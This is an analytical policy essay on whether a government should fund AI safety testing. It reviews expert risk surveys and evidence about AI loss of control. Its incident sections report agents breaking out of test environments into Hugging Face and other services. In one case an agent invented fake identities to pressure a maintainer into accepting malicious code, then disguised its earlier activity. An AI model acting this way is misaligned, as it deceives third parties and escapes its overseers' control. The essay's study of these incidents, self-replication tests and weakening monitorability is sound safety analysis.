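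Three newer studies used different samples and definitions of disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated risks over several rounds and saw each other's reasons between rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the May–June survey of its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk by Soares about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

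| Exercise | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI experts; superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3%; 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | Median 5% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | Experts on the risk in question | Misalignment causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or comparable social harm by late 2030 | Mean about 17% |
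| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | 89 people at the talk, before it began | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median answer "40–60%" |

The Harvard result shows how much the sample and the wording matter. The question was almost the same as one that AI researchers had answered with a median of 5%, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and under the new wording they had to assume that nobody would do much to stop the companies. After the talk, the median answer rose to 60–80%. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

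The 17% for misalignment is less alarming than it looks, because the threshold for catastrophe is inconsistent. It treats $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, but at the $10 million per life that Jones uses, that sum is equivalent to only 10,000. A misaligned system could therefore meet the threshold by causing very expensive damage while leaving people in control. The respondents also gave 18 of the 24 risks they considered at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. They had volunteered to take part and rated only risks in their own fields, which may have selected for the people most worried about each subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges these problems and notes that disagreement was particularly wide on misalignment. Respondents did think that action could help. Their estimate for misalignment fell to 9% when they assumed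 that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce risk, although each respondent was free to imagine different measures.

The regular panel's estimates may be more informative because they depend on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or exceeds the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. All these figures also cover people using AI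 as a weapon, so none isolates loss of control.

Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR, the evaluator formerly called ARC Evals, had already recorded a model at 3.1 hours. The experts' estimates for slow progress therefore probably deserve less weight than when they gave them. Averages also hide much of the uncertainty in the forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half the variation in the panel's forecasts,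 and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

If these numbers are roughly meaningful, however, the sceptics' 0.12% amounts to about 1 in 63,000 a year when spread evenly over the rest of the century. If "existential catastrophe" means that everyone dies, a £100 million institute would break even by removing just under 4% of that risk. At the concerned group's 20%, it would need to remove about 0.02%. The two groups could therefore both support an institute of this size, even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. They would still disagree about stopping AI development or spending 1% of national output on safety, because those policies cost much more.

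Politicians seem to rely more on what AI companies say than on surveys. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could endanger humanity if people managed it poorly. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, replied that governments could not ignore such warnings "because they are right". Altman and Amodei know their models better than outsiders do, but they also benefit when investors believe those models are extraordinarily powerful. Their warnings are a reason to investigate, but neither man gave the Council a probability that anyone could check. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global governance.

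### The case against using the probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on any of these forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic and argue that none works here.

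One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events. A car insurer can predict a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. But no species has built a machine more intelligent than itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the proposed comparisons, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people would lose control of such a machine.

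Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often large impacts occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on the chart. The participants' written reasons contained little quantitative modelling. Some speculated, for example, that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, or leave Earth alone because space has more resources.

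A good track record would not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart confidently by their scores would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare disasters ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the errors to tend towards exaggeration, because people who fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

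The result of the break-even calculation depends on which forecast of extinction risk is used. If the chance of extinction by 2100 is 1%, the institute needs to remove less than half a percent of that risk to break even, but if the chance is one in a million, even removing all of it would not be enough. This is a serious problem for the calculation because, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, no scoring method can show which forecaster to believe.

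Their essay mainly argues against restricting AI, though. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they give restrictions on releasing models openly as an example. They want governments to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A testing body that cannot block a release restricts nobody, and its work on cyberattacks and biological weapons would be useful even if loss of control never happened. Such an institute could therefore be a reasonable policy by their standard, but governments would not be funding it because of an estimated probability of extinction.

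### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader claim, that AI is a normal technology, important but normal in the way electricity was. They expect its effects to arrive over decades as companies and public services learn to use it, which would give people time to notice and correct problems. They argue that good exam scores don't show whether AI will replace workers, let alone whether it will take over. If they are right, sudden loss of control is much less likely.

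The panel's experts made a similar comparison, between AI's impact by 2040 and that of earlier technologies. On average they gave a 35% chance that AI would be a "technology of the century", like electricity, and a 35% chance to the two higher levels combined, whose examples were agriculture and the rise of humans. Most of those who had answered the same question nine months earlier hardly changed their forecasts, although the average rose slightly. These experts therefore find the normal technology view quite plausible, but they think an impact larger than electricity's is at least as likely as one similar to it.

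A government could accept the view that AI is a normal technology and still want a public tester. Aircraft and medicines are normal technologies, and in most rich countries manufacturers cannot sell them until a public authority has checked them. But the view does weaken the case for giving loss of control special priority in the tester's work.

### Uncertainty as a reason to measure

In a comment on the essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and a policy chosen to work across a range of estimates should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That answer is much weaker against a proposal to spend £100 million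 on tests.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that putting probabilities on unique or rare events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. A minister who refuses to name a number still has to decide whether to fund the institute, and declining to fund it also makes sense only on some view of the risk. Stating a number at least lets other people see that view and dispute it.

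Another approach is to report how much of an estimate rests on evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, distinguishes randomness, such as how a die will land, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star with a strength of 1/6, which Lohn calls *belief*. At most four sides could have a star, so the *plausibility* of rolling one is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers measures ignorance, and seeing more sides would narrow it.

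Lohn applies this to two experts who both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%. One has evidence for a catastrophe with a strength of 0.25 and evidence against it with a strength of 0.75. The other has 0.001 for, 0.003 against, and is ignorant about the remaining 0.996. A government should treat them differently, but a single probability hides the difference. More tests would probably not change the first expert's mind, whereas almost any good evidence would be valuable to the second. Lohn thinks that ignorance dominates in AI risk, which makes most real experts more like the second. His method requires experts to state how much they don't know, but it only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since experts could invent three numbers as easily as one.

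The AI Security Institute gave much the same defence of its work in 2024. If people worry that powerful models "might resist human control", it wrote, "then let's measure that risk". This defence works only if tests can reduce ignorance about the risk. The probability of catastrophe depends both on how models behave and on how companies and rival states would behave in a crisis. A government can learn from a test whether a model tries to disable its monitor in a simulated office, but it learns much less about what companies and rival states would do.

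Defenders also compare the institute to insurance. States keep armies, flood barriers and vaccine stocks without agreeing on the exact odds of a war, flood or pandemic, and few people think they should wait until they do. The comparison supports acting under uncertainty, but wars, floods and pandemics have happened before, so officials have some idea of how often to expect them and what helps. Unlike an insurance policy, an institute also pays nothing after a disaster, so its value depends on what other people do with its results beforehand.

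Precaution also needs a limit, or it would justify the institute forever, whatever its tests found. A government that funds testing because it is uncertain could say in advance which results would lead it to spend less. One such result would be that several generations of increasingly capable models never resisted correction, even when testers gave them a good opportunity.

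## The evidence that AI systems could escape human control

In 2023 the British government had little evidence that AI systems might escape human control beyond simple deception games and hypothetical scenarios. By December 2026 it also had measurements and real incidents. To escape, an AI system would need to be able to get beyond its operators' reach and tend to do things they had not authorised. The people and programs overseeing it would also have to miss what it was doing or react too late.

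Most of the evidence bears on either an AI system's ability to escape human control or its tendency to disobey, but not both. When a model breaks into a network because testers told it to, it shows ability but not disobedience. A customer service chatbot may ignore its instructions without having any means of escape. Passive loss of control, in which people stop checking what AI systems do, requires no disobedience, so hacking tests provide little evidence for or against it.

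### Whether a model could copy itself

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, so a system would probably have to copy itself somewhere else before it could resist people permanently.

RepliBench, published by the UK institute's researchers in April 2025, divides self-replication into four parts. A model has to get hold of its own weights, obtain money and computers, install a working copy, and keep that copy running. The researchers tested five leading models on 20 families of tasks covering these skills. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, but on only nine in their hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves. They struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably,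 and the researchers concluded that none of the five was a credible threat.

Those models are now out of date. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the institute said the best models had a success rate of about 60% on self-replication tests, up from 5% in 2023. It had not seen a model try to copy itself unprompted and thought a real-world attempt would probably fail.

A model can do fairly well at each of the four stages of an escape and still be unlikely to complete them all. If it has a 50% chance at each stage and one failure ends the attempt, it completes all four about 6% of the time. If its chance at each stage rises to 90%, it completes them about 66% of the time. The danger could therefore stay small through years of steady improvement and then grow quickly. This calculation is only an illustration, because a real system might retry a failed stage without anyone noticing.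 An escaped model would also need computers to run on. The largest models require many specialised chips, and the few organisations that own enough of them would have a good chance of spotting an unauthorised user.

### Hacking alone

A system trying to leave its developer's computers would have to get past the security around them, so tests of hacking ability are relevant to loss of control as well as to misuse. The UK institute tracks how long a human expert would need to do the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. It first estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to under five months.

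If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, it grows nearly threefold in one year and eightfold in two. If it doubles every five months, it grows about fivefold in one year and 28-fold in two. Estimates of the doubling time depend on a small number of models, so one unusually strong release can change them considerably, but later results showed no sign of a slowdown.

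The institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into step by step. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. An early version completed the attack in three of ten attempts and a newer one in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also solved a range that simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

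The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weakness planted for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend to real companies. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the range in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

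| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's founding mission was to minimise surprise, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

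The result has several caveats. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public could not expect the same performance. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the agents a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A real company's staff might have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack. The sample was also small, and twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%. Even at the low end of that range, the model would usually succeed under these conditions.

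Tests by Irregular, a security company, gave more uneven results. In the hardest exercise in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" and 39% of the "Hard", compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Both did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are an imperfect guide to what models find difficult. But the results suggest that a model able to take over a well-defended simulated network can still fail against the most secure real targets, which may include a leading AI company's own systems.

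These exercises are good evidence that recent models have part of the ability they would need to escape. But because someone had told the model to attack in every exercise, the results are not evidence that models would use this ability without being asked.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The ability to do AI research matters for a different reason, since faster development leaves people less time to check each generation.

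METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, drew on internal company data. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. At that rate, testers who used to have a year to examine a given amount of progress would now have about six months.

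*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites figures from AI companies alongside METR's finding. Anthropic's models write more than 80% of the code the company adds to its codebase, up from low single figures in early 2025, and lead 26% of its AI research and development. At OpenAI, the number of days of work that agents do for each human researcher rose elevenfold in five months.

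METR's evidence is stronger than these figures because METR does not sell AI models, but it has limits. Well-specified tasks have clear criteria for success, whereas much of research is deciding which questions are worth asking. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate. One doubling in speed could be the start of continuing acceleration or a one-time gain from automating routine programming. METR would have to repeat the measurement to see whether the rate was still rising.

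Anthropic has not reached recursive self-improvement, because people still lead about three quarters of its research. However, the boundary between ordinary AI development and recursive self-improvement is unclear. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell the two apart and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks that models' recent progress in programming, mathematics and long-running work has made recursive self-improvement plausible, but argues that nobody has a clear framework for predicting what would follow. METR's result is therefore good evidence that oversight is under growing time pressure, but it does not show that control will fail.

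### The summer 2026 incidents

Until 2026, most evidence that models might act against their developers' wishes came from artificial scenarios. That changed during the summer, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most of them got in by basic means, which is reassuring about the models' skill at the time but also means that escaping a test did not take exceptional ability.

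The best-known incident involved OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. About a thousand agents took part, calling themselves the "Swarm". One of them also got into four other public services during the same test, according to Jungco's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. The agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing, often explaining their reasoning. Thompson's *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) notes that this record made the incident possible to understand. Evidently, it did not lead anyone to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

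Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also got past its constraints in hacking tests, and the UK institute published an account of its own incident on 4 August. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, found the British case new and troubling because an agent had apparently decided for itself to deceive real people.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges in which staff ran seven models a total of 122 times, with access to the open internet and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which outsiders can help to write, and created fake identities to press the project's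 maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

The maintainer refused the code. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a research system. Staff stopped all the runs and contained the incident within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July, so agents had been acting outside the test for up to three days.

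The institute found no resulting real-world harm. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved. It also planned an independent review by METR and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had restricted internet access, added monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and changed how it designs the tests. It then resumed most of its evaluations.

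### What the agents' behaviour means

In the British incident, Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. A fifth is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this on its own, because the nine runs were not independent. One agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort.

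The other five models did nothing comparable in a combined 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that they behave better. If each had about nine runs, a model that misbehaved a fifth of the time would still have about a 13% chance of misbehaving in none of them.

It is also debatable whether the agents disobeyed anyone. The institute had not told them to avoid contacting real people or to use the internet only for downloading tools, because staff assumed that models with alignment training didn't need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the permitted scope. A contractor given an impossible assignment and no rules might cut corners too, though most would know not to invent people to deceive a stranger. The prompt mistake is only a partial explanation, since agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had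 everything they needed to finish the task properly.

The institute does not know when the agents understood that their actions were real. A cyber range is a simulation that testers want the agent to treat as real, so an agent might reasonably take a real website for part of the exercise. If it did, the deception was closer to a move in a game than to fraud, though this would have made no difference to the maintainer. An AI system that cannot tell a simulation from the outside world can do damage whichever one it mistakes for the other, and its operators still have to contain it.

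As far as the institute could tell, the agents acted as they did to finish the task it had set. The *Scientific American* headline "AI agents went rogue again" could mislead readers, because "rogue" suggests a system with aims of its own. The behavior is less frightening than rebellion, but it fits the idea of instrumental convergence quite well. Although the task was narrow and harmless, the agent still found it useful to acquire accounts, recruit help and hide its tracks, all of which make a system harder to control.

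However, none of the agents resisted when staff ended the runs, which is the behaviour that matters most. Nor did any of them try to break out of the institute's isolated environment or attack its systems. Hiding something from a stranger who might reject their code is very different from resisting operators who try to switch them off. The OpenAI agents came closer because they broke out of their environment, but that is also different from resisting an attempt to stop them.

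The most detailed account of the incident came from a government institute that had to admit to inadequate monitoring and faulty prompts, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the developers' new tools were, and AI companies do benefit from that impression. The institute, whose budget depends on public concern about AI, also had reason to publicise a dramatic incident, but it had little reason to invent one that made it look careless.

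### Whether people would notice in time

Human oversight worked in the British incident, though partly through luck. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring of the evaluation itself. The maintainer happened to be careful, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a contained environment. The institute acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

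Developers have since described stronger protections. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists monitoring of every run in full, including the model's written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block the model before anyone at the company uses it. Both would address weaknesses that came to light in the summer. How well they work depends on whether the monitors can recognise bad behaviour. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report by the UK institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

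A few days earlier, the institute's directors had set out its overall judgement in a letter of 29 November to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read the main conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. The directors thought that AI may outpace people's ability to oversee and control it if development continues as it is, but they "remain highly uncertain" about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that the prospect of self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

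The directors were more definite about existing safety techniques. They wrote that these have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable evidence they will be good enough for much more capable models, though they might turn out to be. A new aircraft would stay on the ground without evidence that it was safe, but developers usually release software that people can withdraw and repair, then fix problems as they appear. Which of these AI resembles depends on whether people could still withdraw and repair it after something went wrong.

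Some of the coverage went further than the letter. The headline of Woollacott (2026), *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, includes the word "soon", but the published quotations describe what could happen on the current course and include no date or probability. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) is closer to the original wording.

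The letter is hedged, but it still marks a considerable change in official opinion. In 2023 Sunak had confined loss of control to "the most unlikely but extreme cases". The House of Lords Library records that in October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said publicly that his agency needed to think about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control, though he added that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". A year later, the government's own testers considered it a real possibility that, on the current course, AI would advance faster than the means of controlling it. They are better placed to judge this than most people because they test unreleased models. But their judgement also depends on predictions about future models and the pace of safety research, where their tests give them much less of an advantage.

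### The case for alarm

People alarmed by this evidence can point out that ability, tendency and weak oversight were all present in the same events. In the Hugging Face breach, agents capable of leaving their test environment did so, and nobody stopped them before they had reached someone else's systems. That is a complete example, though a small and temporary one, of AI systems escaping human control. It was one of several such incidents at different organisations within a few months, so a single careless laboratory cannot explain them all.

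Models have improved since then. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the British incident, never solved Zero Energy, but its successors solved it every time. A system with the successors' hacking skills and the persistence of the agent in July would not need to rely on basic weaknesses or a gullible maintainer.

Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast the future of AI at OpenAI and now runs a small research organisation. He told US senators in September that if AI companies automated their research and development, they would have swarms of agents hundreds of times the size of the one that attacked Hugging Face (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). People at these companies would then resemble a board of directors, relying on AI-written explanations to understand what was going on. He put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50%. His estimate is a personal guess,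 open to all the objections that Narayanan and Kapoor raise, but the change he describes has already partly happened in programming.

The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam worries that the evidence will become misleading. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, he argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to observe how they behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. If he is right, models will increasingly seem aligned whether or not they are. For someone who accepts this argument, bad behaviour in tests is evidence of danger but good behaviour is very little evidence of safety, so it is hard to say which results would be reassuring. The argument may still be right, since a bank has the same problem with an employee who knows when the auditors are coming.

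The incidents arose in tests, but that is only partly reassuring. Testers watch agents more closely than most users do and review the records when something looks wrong, so they are likely to find such behaviour first. After its own incident, the UK institute began auditing past evaluations for similar unnoticed cases. A company that uses agents for its own research also gives them wide access and fewer restrictions than customers get, so this work resembles the July test more than ordinary use. Very rare behaviour also matters at scale. If an agent exceeded its authority once in 10,000 runs, a test of 122 runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a company carrying out a million runs a day would have about 100 cases daily.

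### The case for calm

One argument for less alarm is that people regained control in every known incident. The British agents acted in unusual conditions that the institute had deliberately created, with filters off and the internet open. The institute found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Its staff ended the incident by stopping the runs and corrected the main weaknesses within about two months. The incidents also did less harm than the accidents that taught lessons in aviation and at chemical plants.

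Staying permanently beyond human control is also far harder than getting into a website. A runaway system would have to keep working while its developer, the companies hosting its copies, the police and probably several governments tried to shut it down. It would need electricity, chips and money for as long as it lasted. Neither Zero Energy nor RepliBench tests a model against people who know about it and are trying to stop it. The institute's range had no security team. Defenders can use AI too, although Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency for cyber defence, warned in September that they cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can.

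Alarming predictions about AI and hacking have also been premature. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of Britain, the United States and three allies warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. This argument weakened on 30 November, when Burnham told the parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. But in those attacks, people used AI as a weapon, and a surge in misuse does not make an AI system more likely to act against its operators.

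AI companies may also benefit from alarm about AI. Rules written in a panic could favor the companies that issue the warnings, because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors may not be able to. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, advises taking Anthropic's warnings seriously without using them as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with China. These risks are a good reason to be careful about remedies, but they have no bearing on whether a model reached Hugging Face.

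### How far the premise holds

The two sides mostly accept the same facts but disagree about how far to extrapolate from them. The modest version of the premise is that AI systems can act outside the bounds their operators set, for a time and with real effects on other people. Events in the summer of 2026 established this, and it does not depend on models improving further.

The next premise in the argument for state testing is about catastrophe, so the argument requires a stronger claim, that AI systems could escape and stay beyond control long enough to do enormous damage. The incidents are not direct evidence for this claim, because the systems did not resist and people quickly regained control. But AI systems are becoming more capable, oversight is weakening, and the barriers that held in July did so partly by luck. The evidence therefore makes a lasting loss of control considerably more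 plausible than it was in 2023, but it does not show that any existing system could cause one.

The clearest evidence that an AI system could escape permanently would be one that kept running outside its operators' control while people who knew about it tried to stop it. Researchers could look for weaker evidence by placing copies of a model on a simulated network and having a team of defenders try to remove them. If capable models repeatedly lost these contests, permanent escape would be less of a concern. If they began to win, a government would have good reason to act before anything similar happened outside a simulation.

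## Why a government should do the testing, and what testing can show

Even if AI systems could escape human control, a government would need further reasons to pay people to look for the warning signs. AI developers already test their own models and publish long reports on the risks, and since the autumn of 2026 some have let outside evaluators work inside the company. The fourth premise in the argument for state testing is that developers, left to themselves, will still test too little. The fifth is that a public body can find warning signs in time for someone to act on them.

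### Why developers might test too little

Much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people who neither own the company that caused it nor use its products. Suppose that an extra month of testing would cost a company £100 million in lost sales and cut the chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000. The disaster would destroy the company, which is worth £500 billion, and do £10 trillion of damage to everyone else. The extra month is worth £50 million to the company's owners, so they would rather skip it. It is worth just over £1 billion to society as a whole, about ten times what it costs.

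Courts usually narrow this gap by making companies pay for the harm they do. But everything this company owns would cover only a twentieth of the damage, and nobody could sue after human extinction. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Hiring a private evaluator does not solve the problem either, because the company still decides how much testing to buy. A state can pay for the extra month's work itself, although a tester without legal powers cannot make the company wait for the results.

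Developers also know more about their models than the public does. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

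However, the outsider who read the private version worked for a non-profit. The UK institute's researchers do not learn how developers train the leading models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. The gap in knowledge is therefore a good reason for independent testing, but a weaker one for government testing.

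Another reason is that safety knowledge is a public good, meaning one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to charge everyone who benefits. A company that invents a better test for deception bears the whole cost, and if it publishes the test, its competitors get it for free. It therefore has reason to do less of this research than would be useful, or to keep the results to itself. The UK institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). But charities can provide public goods too. METR, for example, runs on donations and publishes much of its work. The UK institute also keeps a lot of its research private, so taxpayers are paying partly for knowledge that most of the world cannot use.

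States also hold secret information that testers need. Testers can't judge whether a chatbot's instructions for a biological weapon would work unless they know what does, and governments have good reason not to publish that. The institute recruits from the intelligence agencies, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director in the spring of 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A private firm could do this testing only if the state gave its staff security clearance and shared the secret information with them.

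This argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Intelligence agencies have studied weapons for decades, but they are unlikely to have comparable information on AI systems that resist being switched off. Still, an agency that knows how real intruders get past good defences is well placed to judge whether a model could break out of a guarded data centre.

The most familiar reason for government testing is that companies have a conflict of interest. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak told the *New York Times* in 2026, repeating a metaphor from Hogarth's 2023 progress report. An employee who finds a serious danger in a new model may delay a product that colleagues have worked on for months, and may also own shares in the company. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion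 at the beginning of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by the spring of 2026. Few people could be expected to ignore that much money when deciding whether a test result was worrying.

### Whether they do test too little

These reasons only make too little testing likely, but the institute provides some direct evidence that it happens. By May 2026 its staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. Developers had tested these models too, so they had either missed the gaps or left them unfixed. But most of the institute's published examples show misuse rather than loss of control, with testers talking a model into helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

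The best evidence on loss of control comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. In March 2026, METR examined the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its users or developers. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). But it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

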